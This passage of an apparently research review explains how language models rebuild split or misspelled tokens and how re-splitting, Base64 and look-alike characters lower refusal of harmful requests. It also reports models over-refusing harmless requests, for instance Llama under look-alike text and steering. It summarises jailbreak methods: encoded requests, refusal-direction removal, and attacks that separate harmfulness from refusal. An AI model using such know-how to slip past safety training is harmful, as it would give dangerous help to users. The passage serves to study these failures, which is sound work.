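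For pairs with different first pieces, patching the attention output at Layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component at any layer. Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so Layer 1 is the second layer. Patching any component before it had no effect. The best MLP patch, at Layer 2, closed 28%.

The result reversed for pairs with different second pieces. Patching attention at Layer 1 closed 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP in the same layer closed 53%. Attention wrote almost the same vector in both runs (average similarity 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words that began with different pieces). The researchers conclude that attention first brings information about the earlier piece to the last position, and the MLP then combines it with the last piece.

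Attention at Layer 1 also moves information between ordinary words, so the effect might have had nothing to do with rebuilding. To check, the researchers repeated the patch on two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", using a slightly different measure because a pair of words has no one-token version. On that measure, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for two-word sequences and 50.8% for split words.

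They also checked how the two patches affected the model's predictions. The table shows how often the most likely next token matched the one for the whole word from the successful run.

| Run | Attention patch, first piece differs | MLP patch, second piece differs |
|---|---|---|
| Failed split, no patch | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Failed split, patched from an unrelated word | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Failed split, patched from the successful word | 27.6% | 26.8% |
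| Successful split | 60.4% | 64.0% |

The patch from an unrelated word had almost no effect on the most likely next token, which makes a spurious effect less likely. But it closed 8% of the canonicity gap for attention and 12% for the MLP, so a small part of the 53% measured for each may not be specific to the word.

Within attention, most of the effect came from three heads. Patching all three closed 39% of the gap, more than the sum of the 17% closed by head 27 alone and the 7% closed by the other two together. Almost all of their effect came from the content they copied from the first piece, and changing where they attended made little difference. The vectors they wrote were only slightly similar to the whole word's input vector, averaging 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Attention therefore supplies some information about the first piece, and the word itself forms later.

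Setting the Layer 1 MLP's output to zero at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop from removing any one MLP. Removing the MLP in the layer before caused a similar drop. Canonicity stayed well above the level of a typical failed split, so rebuilding the word doesn't depend entirely on any one MLP.

Kaplan and colleagues proposed that MLPs retrieve a stored word. Busigin and Pinter tested this by multiplying the Layer 1 MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly up to the normal strength and then fell. They argue that retrieval would have produced a sudden step. This is weaker evidence than the patching results because they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it. The experiment shows that later layers respond smoothly to the MLP's output, but they could respond the same way to a vector the MLP had retrieved.

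### Longer words take more layers

For words in more than two pieces, Busigin and Pinter used pairs of words that differ only in the first piece, such as "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion". They patched the whole hidden state at the last piece, one layer at a time, and looked for the first layer at which patching closed 80% of the gap. That layer was Layer 2 for words in two pieces, Layer 5 for three and Layer 6 for six. The third piece added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one.

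These layers come before layer 15, where Kaplan and colleagues could best read out re-split words. The results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. A patch at layer 2 succeeds if the hidden state contains enough information for later layers to finish the word, even if that state doesn't yet resemble the word's input vector.

The position of the differing piece also matters. When only the middle of three pieces differed, the patch reached 80% at Layer 3, two layers sooner than when the first piece differed. This suggested that information passes through the middle positions to reach the last one. To test this, the researchers copied hidden states at the middle positions from the failed run into the successful one. The middle pieces were the same in both words, so any damage had to come from information those positions had received from the first piece.

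Each middle position passed on information for two or three layers, about one layer later than the position before it. Changing all the middle positions at Layer 2 lowered canonicity by 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. The 21% drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from changing each position separately, so the positions partly compensate for one another. Most of the canonicity still remained, which suggests that much of the information reaches the last piece directly or in other layers.

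### Models with older position schemes rebuild words later

Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, but some models needed far more layers than others. This difference matched the models' positional encoding, which is how they represent the order of tokens. GPT-2 and similar models add a learned position vector to each token's vector. Newer models mostly use RoPE, which rotates the queries and keys in attention so that the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. A third method, ALiBi, lowers attention scores as distance grows.

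The table shows the first layer at which patching the last piece closed 80% of the gap, for seven of the twelve models.

| Model | Positional encoding | Total layers | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | RoPE | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2-7B | RoPE | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RoPE | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
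| OPT-6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Busigin and Pinter suggest that a RoPE head can find the previous token in one step, while a model with learned position vectors must first compute, for example, that position 7 comes just after position 6. They have not tested this explanation.

Positional encoding may not be the cause, because nobody trained two models that differed only in that respect. GPT-J-6B and OPT-6.7B are about the same size and use the same tokenizer, but they had different training data and MLP designs. GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-1.3B share a tokenizer and training data but differ in size. The standard for selecting test pairs also varied by model. To get enough pairs, the researchers accepted a canonicity difference of 0.05 in GPT-Neo-1.3B, compared with 0.30 in Llama 2-7B. Even so, no other property they compared, including size,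 tokenizer and training data, separated the fast models from the slow ones.

### An early probe for failed words

If rebuilding happens this early, an early hidden state should reveal whether it will succeed. For Llama 2-7B, Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest. They averaged each group's hidden states at the last piece after Layer 2, and used the direction from one average to the other as a probe:

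d = (μ_success − μ_failure) / ‖μ_success − μ_failure‖

To score a new split word, they projected its hidden state onto d. The AUROC was 0.94 for words on their own. A second probe, built from split words in Wikipedia sentences, scored 0.97 on such words. When they shuffled the labels, the AUROC fell to chance. The direction from isolated words also worked on different words in sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91. Across the twelve models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences.

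These figures describe an easier task than a real system would face. The researchers left out the middle 60% of splits, so the probe only had to separate clear successes from clear failures. They also tested only re-split words, not misspelled ones.

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) tried to predict when five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters would fail on whole prompts. They deleted words, replaced them, shuffled the letters inside them or inserted irrelevant sentences. A probe on the first layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted whether the model would answer wrongly, with a mean AUROC of 0.78. A lower score is unsurprising, since a model can rebuild every word and still get the question wrong. The scores also cover both lightly and heavily damaged prompts, so the probe may partly have detected how damaged a prompt was.

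Garg and Beck also patched hidden states from the clean prompt into the run on the damaged prompt. In early layers, the patch had the most effect at the positions of the damaged words. In later layers, it had more effect at undamaged positions, and eventually mainly at the last position of the prompt. By then, correcting a word at its own position makes little difference because the model has already moved the information elsewhere. The layer where this shift happened varied by task.

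### Text fed in as single characters

In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a question such as "What is natural gas?" reaches the model one character at a time. To measure how many of the original tokens the model had rebuilt, they compared the hidden state at every character with the input vectors of the whole vocabulary, and kept the five closest tokens for each. The recovery score at layer l is

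R(l) = |T ∩ P(l)| / |T|

T is the set of distinct tokens in the normal version of the text, and P(l) contains every token that was among the five closest at any position. If T is "What", "is", "natural", "gas" and "?", and P(l) contains all of them except "natural", the score is 4/5, or 0.8.

The score counts a token wherever it appears. "Natural" would count even if it appeared only at the letters of "gas", perhaps because the model associates the two words. The researchers therefore ran a stricter version that counted a token only if it appeared at one of its own characters. Scores fell slightly, but the models ranked in the same order and showed the same pattern across layers. The pattern also changed little when the researchers kept between 1 and 20 tokens per position instead of 5.

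The table shows results on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each cell gives accuracy on normally tokenized text, the change in percentage points when the text is split into single characters, and the highest recovery score at any layer, as a percentage.

| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 96.8, −3.5, 96.8 | 95.6, −2.3, 53.8 | 88.6, −35.8, 69.9 |
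| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 90.6, −4.0, 96.6 | 91.6, −4.0, 55.4 | 76.6, −33.8, 71.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.7, −5.9, 96.4 | 85.3, −9.1, 51.1 | 73.9, −33.4, 55.9 |
| OpenbookQA | 87.8, −7.8, 95.7 | 86.6, −8.2, 51.6 | 77.0, −30.8, 58.6 |

To test whether the models use the rebuilt words, the researchers removed each word's direction from the hidden states at its characters:

h ← h − ⟨h, w⟩ w

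Here w is the vector the model uses to produce that token as output. The formula removes the whole component along w if w has length 1. The researchers applied this removal from a chosen layer to the end of the model. Accuracy fell sharply when they started in the early layers where words first became recoverable, but very little when they started in late layers.

The researchers conclude that the models depend on the rebuilt words in the early layers but not in the later ones. That is plausible, but starting the deletion earlier also changes more layers, so some of the extra damage may come from the larger intervention. The paper also reports no control that removes an unrelated direction, which would show how much damage any deletion of this size causes.

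In another experiment, Yang and colleagues blocked only the attention among characters of the same token. Accuracy again fell most when they started in early layers. They then blocked this attention in just the first five layers, so that every run changed the same number of layers, and recovery scores fell in all three models.

They also applied the block to a single word. When a model received "What is the capital of France?" as characters, it gave "Paris" a probability of 99.98%. When they blocked attention only among the letters of "France", "Paris" fell to 18%, with "Rome" at 17% and "Berlin" at 12%. All three are capital cities, so the block left the model's general processing intact and mostly removed the information about which country the question named. This is only one example, but it shows the effect of failing to rebuild a word more directly than the average scores do.

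### Why Llama-3.2-3B loses so much more than Gemma-2-9B

Gemma-2-9B rebuilds most tokens in its early layers. Llama-3.2-3B rebuilds only about a quarter of them there and most of the rest in its middle and late layers. Removing the few words rebuilt early greatly reduced Llama's accuracy, while removing words only in the later layers had little effect. This is probably because most of Llama's words form too late for the layers that interpret the question. Llama's highest recovery score, 71% on ARC-Challenge, includes many words rebuilt too late to help.

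Size probably matters as well, since the Gemma model has three times as many parameters. Within a model family, larger models rebuilt more words early and lost less accuracy. On ARC-Easy, Gemma-2-2B lost 33.7 points, almost as many as Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 with 3 billion and 2.3 with 7 billion.

Neither explanation covers every model. Qwen2.5-3B is the same size as the Llama model but lost less than a fifth as much. Mistral-7B had recovery scores similar to those of Qwen2.5-7B, yet it lost 58.4 points. Yang and colleagues tested two design differences, but neither explained the gaps between model families. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, which covers 27 languages, also found that stronger models are not necessarily more robust to unusual splits.

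Qwen2.5-7B casts doubt on the recovery score itself, because the score never rose above about 55%, yet the model lost only 2 to 9 points. Its low score came mainly from long tokens. It recovered 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters, compared with 82% for Gemma. Qwen may represent long words in a form far from their input vectors, where this method can't detect them. It may also be able to work with partly rebuilt words. The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

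Work on misspellings found a similar difference between Gemma and Llama. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". They then inserted stray characters into the definition, turning "young" into "youneg". They also tested the correct word split into the same number of tokens, such as "y" + "oung", to separate the effect of the error from the effect of extra tokens. They looked for neurons that were more active for the misspelled word than for the correct word, whether whole or split. Gemma 2 had many of these neurons in its early layers and few in its late ones, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in their late layers.

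This supports the idea that Gemma does more of the rebuilding in early layers, but other results complicate it. Qwen also has many typo neurons in late layers and handles single characters well. In the two larger Gemma models, more typo neurons were active in early layers when the model got the word wrong, so some of them may respond to an error without helping to correct it. Turning off the typo neurons in Gemma-2-2B lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, but it also lowered accuracy on correctly spelled ones from 100% to 84%, so these neurons do more than deal with errors.

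### Rebuilding comes in degrees

Most of these experiments sort words into successes and failures, but the underlying measures are continuous. As canonicity falls, the model's predictions move steadily further from those for the whole word. The attention patch in Llama 2-7B had a partial effect, raising the average similarity to the target word from 0.44 to 0.69, about halfway to the successful split's 0.91.

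Scrambled words show the same gradual change. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) scrambled a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the letters between the first and last in long words, then tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters on them. With half of these letters scrambled, "relationship" could become "relatinioshp". They measured the same cosine similarity as Busigin and Pinter, but at every layer. By the final layer, the models had almost perfectly rebuilt words with a quarter of the inner letters scrambled. With all of them scrambled, the similarity reached only about 0.5. Removing the rest of the sentence made little difference, so the models relied mostly on the word's letters.

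Wang and colleagues also checked that these scores reflect the model's behaviour. When one version of a word was much more scrambled than another, the version with the lower similarity score almost always changed the model's predictions more. The link was weaker when the versions were about equally scrambled, so small differences in the score may not mean much.

A partly rebuilt word can be a weak version of the right word or the beginning of a different one. For example, the model continued the "d" in "advance" + "d" as "draft" or "diet". In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the similarity for heavily scrambled words rose at first and then fell in the later layers. Wang and colleagues think the larger model reinterprets such words as unrelated ones. Mehta and colleagues found another kind of intermediate stage, shorter pieces of the word such as "Lay" on the way to "Layla".

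A model may therefore rebuild a word well enough to answer a question about it, even though the resulting hidden state still differs from the whole word's. The mismatch account of missed refusals depends on such cases. It also requires refusal to be more sensitive to this difference than understanding is, but none of these experiments measured refusal.

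## What models understand and what they refuse when text is altered

Researchers can also study altered text without looking inside a model, by comparing its replies to plain and altered versions of the same prompt. They can use harmless questions to measure how much the model still understands and harmful requests to measure how often it still refuses.

### Most ability survives re-splitting in English

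Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-trained models on 20 sets of questions covering science, common sense, mathematics and reading. Each model received the questions in their canonical tokenization, split at random into smaller tokens, and split into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept, averaged over the 20 sets.

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
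|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Stronger models seem to cope better, since ranking the models by their scores on normal text gives the same order. But the losses behind the averages vary widely. With random splits, Qwen lost only 2.2 points on easy science questions but 16.8 on Winograd, a test of what a pronoun refers to. When the same science questions were split into characters, OLMo's score fell from 85% to 36%, not far above guessing.

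Guessing also inflates these percentages. A model that understood nothing would still score about 25% on a test with four options. On Winogrande, which has two options, Qwen scored 46% with normal tokens. Guessing would score about 50%, so Qwen showed no real ability that re-splitting could reduce.

Zheng and colleagues made the tokenizer skip merges at random, at varying rates, to test whether finer splits lower a model's scores more. Scores generally fell as the number of tokens grew.

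For some tasks a different split helps. The researchers tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks that depend on individual letters or digits.

| Task | Canonical split | Alternative split |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words to fit an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the right description of some code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting 10-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

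For the first three tasks, the alternative was to split the text into single characters. For arithmetic, the researchers changed only how the digits were grouped. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping from the right gives "1", "000" and "000", which matches millions, thousands and units. Re-splitting therefore doesn't always degrade the input, and a model that refuses less often afterwards isn't necessarily confused in general.

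### Garbled answers can hide understanding

As noted earlier, models without instruction training reply to re-split prompts in garbled words. To check whether they can read re-split text, Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat single re-split words. The version without instruction training succeeded 90.8% of the time, almost as often as the instruction-trained version, at 92.0%.

Both versions were then given a re-split word and a real misspelling of it, and asked which was misspelled. They scored 48.2% and 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Both could recover the word, but apparently neither could tell an odd split from a spelling mistake. The untrained version probably continued what looked like mistakes in the prompt, while the trained one had learned to reply fluently whatever the prompt looked like.

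Further training runs on a smaller Llama model support this. Instruction training produced fluent replies to re-split prompts as long as a template separated the instruction from the response. When the researchers removed the template, the share of common English words in the replies fell from 79% to 7%. The ability to read re-split text therefore comes before instruction training, at least for single words, and a test that measures only the quality of replies would miss it.

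### Languages with heavily split words

Most tokenizers favour English because it makes up so much of the text they learn their merges from. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the comparison in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its normal score on average, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. With single characters, they lost 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9% respectively. The same Llama model lost about 12% with random splits in Zheng and colleagues' English tests, although the two groups used different questions.

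The models' performance fell more in languages whose words normally take more tokens. In English, too, the models were more likely to fail on a re-split question if its canonical tokenization already contained many fragments, even after the researchers allowed for whether the model could answer the question normally. They caution that they can't separate the effect of fragmentation from other causes, such as how much of each language was in the training data.

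Re-splitting usually makes a prompt longer, which could by itself hurt performance. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated one test using only splits within 5% of the canonical length. Most of the loss remained, so the position of the boundaries matters as well as their number. Larger models lost somewhat less. On a reading task, the loss was 14.6% for Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and 10.8% for Qwen3 with 14 billion.

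The researchers left nine languages out of the main comparison, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits text in those languages almost into single characters. It splits ordinary Tamil about as finely as it splits extremely altered English.

### The generalisation-gap hypothesis

Models can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even when they still mostly understand them. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) found that splitting the same text into different tokens can make open models more likely to comply with such requests. Ghosh and Jyothi know of this result only for English so far.

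The best-known explanation, proposed by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt in *Jailbroken* (2023), is that safety training generalises less widely than ability does. General training covers a wide range of text, including encodings, ciphers and internet spellings, while safety training uses a much smaller and more conventional set of examples. A model may therefore learn to follow instructions in some forms of text without learning to refuse harmful ones in those forms. They called this mismatched generalisation, and also proposed a second cause of failure, a conflict between the aims of following instructions and staying safe.

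Their clearest evidence came from comparing two OpenAI models on Base64. In one test with 32 harmful requests, every reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smaller model, was off topic or showed that it had not understood, so it was safe only because it couldn't read the text. Only 3% of GPT-4's replies were like that. GPT-4 refused 81% of the Base64 requests and answered 16%, compared with 3% answered in plain text. The difference is about four requests, so its exact size means little.

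Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem. A model has to learn to refuse harmful requests in each new form of text it learns to read. They also argued that a filter needs to be about as capable as the model it protects, since a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a request written in it.

The hypothesis describes behaviour more than mechanism. It predicts that refusal will fail on unfamiliar text the model can read, but it is compatible with the fragment, mismatch and enforcement accounts of how that happens.

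### Understood and refused, understood and answered, not understood

Suppose someone alters a harmful request more and more heavily. At first the model understands the request and refuses it. Eventually it can't work out what the text says. If it stops refusing before it stops understanding, there is a range in between where it understands the request and answers it. The width of this range depends on the model and the kind of alteration, and the range may not exist. It widens as the model gets better at understanding altered text, unless refusal improves at the same rate.

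Base64 tests on newer open models show how important the third zone is. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about the weights that models need to produce harmful answers, but it also reports tests of encoded requests. None of the three models tested could decode ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Llama-3.1-8B couldn't decode Base64 either, so the researchers dropped it from that test.

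The researchers scored replies from the two remaining models on a scale from 0, for a refusal or a harmless reply, to 1, for a specific and useful harmful answer. The plain-text scores come from a separate test in the same study that used requests from the same collection.

| Model | Plain English | Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 | 0.139 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 | 0.112 |

The increase for the 32-billion-parameter model is smaller than the variation between runs. The increase for the 14-billion-parameter model is larger than that variation but still small. Most of the average comes from the roughly one-fifth of its Base64 replies that scored above 0.3.

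A low score could mean that Qwen refused, or that it decoded the request badly and wrote something useless, because both count as harmless on the scale. The Base64 result therefore can't show whether Qwen's safety training extends to encoded text or its decoding was too poor to test that.

### When a model refuses harmless text too

Counting refusals of harmful requests has a similar problem, because a model may refuse everything written in an odd way. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested for this by sending four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, in plain text and in look-alike characters. They define the harm gap as

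Δ = r_harmful − r_harmless

where each r is the share of requests refused. A gap of 1 means the model refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones. At 0, harm makes no difference to how often it refuses.

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain: gap | Look-alike: harmful refused | Look-alike: harmless refused | Look-alike: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
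| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 0.81 | 91% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 0.79 | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 0.37 | 91% | 63% | 0.28 |

When requests were written with look-alike characters, Llama refused harmless and harmful ones equally often, although all four models could decode between 88% and 98% of the text when asked to. Someone who tested only harmful requests would miss this and conclude that Llama was the safest model, and that the characters made Mistral much safer but had little effect on the other three.

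Tests of encoded requests usually include instructions that tell the model the text is encoded and ask it to work with that text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore also sent those instructions with unaltered text. Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%. Qwen's barely changed, from 11% to 12%, and reached 33% only when the researchers also altered the characters. Because the words were intact, a failure to rebuild them can't explain most of Llama's behaviour in this test.

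A second alphabet, Unicode's bold mathematical letters, gave quite different results. Llama, Qwen and Tülu could decode it perfectly. Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, Tülu refused 44% and 6%, and Qwen refused 86% and 9%. Llama and Tülu had each refused more than 90% of the harmful requests in plain text, so they refused fewer of them here even though they could read the letters. Mistral couldn't read the bold letters at all and refused every request of both kinds, so a test of harmful requests alone would have given it a perfect score.

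These figures don't show how many of the requests that models didn't refuse received a useful harmful answer. The researchers did not report this number because the automatic judge they tried was unreliable. It marked 61% to 70% of replies to plain, harmless requests as successful attacks.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tracked safety behaviour in Tülu, whose makers released versions from three successive stages of training. Between the first stage and the last, the harm gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80 in plain text and from 0.20 to 0.46 with look-alike characters. Later training therefore also helped with altered text, mostly by reducing refusals of harmless requests, but altered text stayed about as far behind plain text as before. This fits a moderate version of the generalisation-gap hypothesis, in which training on ordinary text helps with unfamiliar text without closing the difference. The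 difference between plain and altered text temporarily grew from 0.35 to 0.50 in the middle stage, so the two don't always improve at the same rate.

### Current frontier models

The models in these experiments are small or old. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the Anthropic model in the 2023 tests, are more than three years old, and the open models have between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Claude v1.3 gave no clear reply to 91% of requests in ROT13, and GPT-4 gave none to 62%. Wei and colleagues already suspected that GPT-5 might be able to read ROT13. Current frontier models can almost certainly read many forms of altered text that the 2023 models could not, so results that depended on poor decoding no longer apply to them.

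Their refusals have probably improved as well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is any prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement and reports that internal and external jailbreak testing also found Astra more robust.

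Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Claude Fable 5.1, but Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

These results cover jailbreaks and harmful requests in general, so they don't show how well a model handles altered spelling. A model could reach 91.5% by refusing nearly all role-play tricks and a much smaller share of encoded text, or the reverse. Current models may not be as weak against altered spelling as GPT-4 was in 2023, but a high overall refusal rate doesn't mean the weakness is gone.

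Another difficulty in testing commercial systems is that a refusal may not come from the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three layers that contribute to a single reported rate: a classifier that checks the input, the model's own written refusal, and a filter on the output. On a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, the classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model wrote a refusal to another 6.2%. The classifier accounted for almost three quarters of the total. If altered spelling lowered a rate like this one, a tester who recorded only the total wouldn't know whether the classifier or the model had missed the request.

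### Why replies can't settle which account is right

Suppose a model refuses a request in plain text but answers it after the text is re-split. If the model can repeat the re-split text perfectly when a tester asks it to, that is good evidence against the explanation that it never rebuilds the words. But the model may still fail to decode the same text when it arrives as a request.

The fragment, mismatch and enforcement accounts all predict exactly these replies, so the test can't choose between them.

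Trying many different splits is only limited help in deciding between the fragment account and the mismatch account. Under the fragment account, refusals should fall as the splits get finer because fewer of the familiar tokens remain. Under the mismatch account, refusals should also fall, because finer splits tend to make the rebuilt words less like the originals. A plot of refusals against the number of tokens could therefore show the same downward curve in both cases.

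The tester could ask the model directly whether the altered request is harmful. A correct answer would show that the model can make this judgement when asked, but not that it did so while answering the request, because the plain-text question may have prompted the judgement.

Harmless controls rule out some mistakes, but they don't solve this problem. Zhang, Xu and colleagues showed that Llama-3.1-8B refused harmful and harmless look-alike text at the same rate. They tried to explain the lack of difference with probes on the model's hidden states, but withdrew the attempt. The faults they report in their methods include scoring a probe on the same prompts it was trained on, which allowed it to recognise individual prompts instead of detecting harm. It is unknown whether Llama failed to distinguish the harmful requests from the harmless ones, or distinguished them and refused both.

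## Whether refusal responds to alarming words or to harmful meaning

When a model refuses a harmful request in plain English, it could be responding to what the request would lead to, or just to words that often appear in such requests. Misspelling a word could prevent a refusal triggered by that word, but a refusal triggered by harmful meaning should survive any alteration the model can read in time. Researchers can't tell which is happening from replies alone, so they have looked for internal values that accompany refusal, and have varied wording and harm separately.

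### The refusal direction

The idea of a refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states at the template tokens between the instruction and the reply. For each layer l and token position i, they subtracted one average from the other:

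r(l, i) = mean of h(l, i) over harmful instructions − mean of h(l, i) over harmless instructions

This calculation, called a difference of means, is the one Busigin and Pinter used to build their probe for failed words. It gives one candidate direction for each layer and position. The researchers tested the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

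Adding this direction to the hidden states made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction from every layer and position largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests.

The direction therefore controls refusal in these models, but the experiment doesn't show what activates it. Harmful and harmless instructions differ in vocabulary, topic and phrasing as well as in harm, and any of these differences could activate the direction.

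Later work has mostly challenged the claim that only one direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of unclear requests. The directions differed, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

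In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) examined 70 harmful requests, of which the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 and answered 29. The best single direction in the model's hidden state predicted which requests it would refuse with an AUROC of 0.73, while a probe using the whole hidden state reached about 0.85. The sample is small, and in another model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the probe did not improve on the single direction.

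*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that models share the refusal direction across languages. That would be hard to explain if the direction only tracked particular English words, although it could still respond to their translations.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

As described earlier, Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how the two are related at each layer, as groundwork for a training method that ties them together. They computed both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, using the difference-of-means formula and scaling each result to length 1. The calculations differed only in token position, with the harmfulness direction taken from the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction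 from the template token after it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions peaks around layer 12 and then falls through layers 20 to 28. At layer 27 they are nearly orthogonal, so a hidden state can have a strong component along one and almost none along the other. Chua and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks exploited this separation. One kind left the harmfulness signal in place and suppressed refusal, another did the opposite, and a third, which disguised the request as computer code, suppressed both.

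Llama 2-7B, which also has 32 layers, has usually gathered the information needed to rebuild a word by layer 6. The directions for harmfulness and refusal separate much later, at least for plain text. The comparison is rough because similarity between directions doesn't show which layer determines refusal or which earlier hidden states it depends on.

Reading harmfulness at the last token of the instruction is also a problem because that token varies from prompt to prompt, whereas the template token is always the same. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, this last token explained the readings along the harmfulness direction. Such a direction could partly record whether a prompt ends in, say, a question mark. It probably contains more than that, because readings from identically trained models still agreed well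 (a correlation of 0.74) after the researchers removed the effect of the last token.

Experiments that change the harmfulness signal give better evidence that it is separate from refusal. Zhao and colleagues gave a model a harmless instruction, then asked whether the instruction could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". It normally answered "No". Shifting its hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but shifting them along the refusal direction mostly did not.

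A commenter on the researchers' summary of the work objected that answering "No" is not the same as refusing. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly encodes the tokens a model uses to refuse, and that what those tokens mean depends on context. This weakens half of the test, because if the refusal direction promotes "No" anyway, an unchanged "No" is poor evidence that the model's judgement stayed the same. The switch to "Certainly" is more convincing because it goes against the usual wording of a refusal.

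Other work suggests that models can represent harm without refusing. *Mood Matters* (2026) reports that the internal representation of harmful intent stays stable across sentence forms, including forms that models fail to refuse. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) examined 13 cases in which prompts expressed the same position but models refused only one version. Restoring the internal difference between the versions brought back the refusal in 12 cases.

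As with guard models, the right fix when altered text gets past refusal depends on what failed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out that developers should repair the link between the harmfulness signal and refusal if the signal survives, and use more or better safety data if it is degraded.

### How much of a model's knowledge refusal uses

A model's refusals may use little of its ability to tell whether something is wrong. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have released versions from many stages of training. A set of directions separating moral from neutral text formed early and was almost complete by the end of general training. The refusal direction was mostly new after safety training, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the earlier model.

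Reblitz-Richardson then patched parts of this moral representation between 42 matched pairs of requests, starting with a single harm direction and adding more moral content in steps. The model's moral judgements kept changing as the patch grew, but its refusals changed about as much with the harm direction alone as with the larger patches. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral representation, and wording might be part of that.

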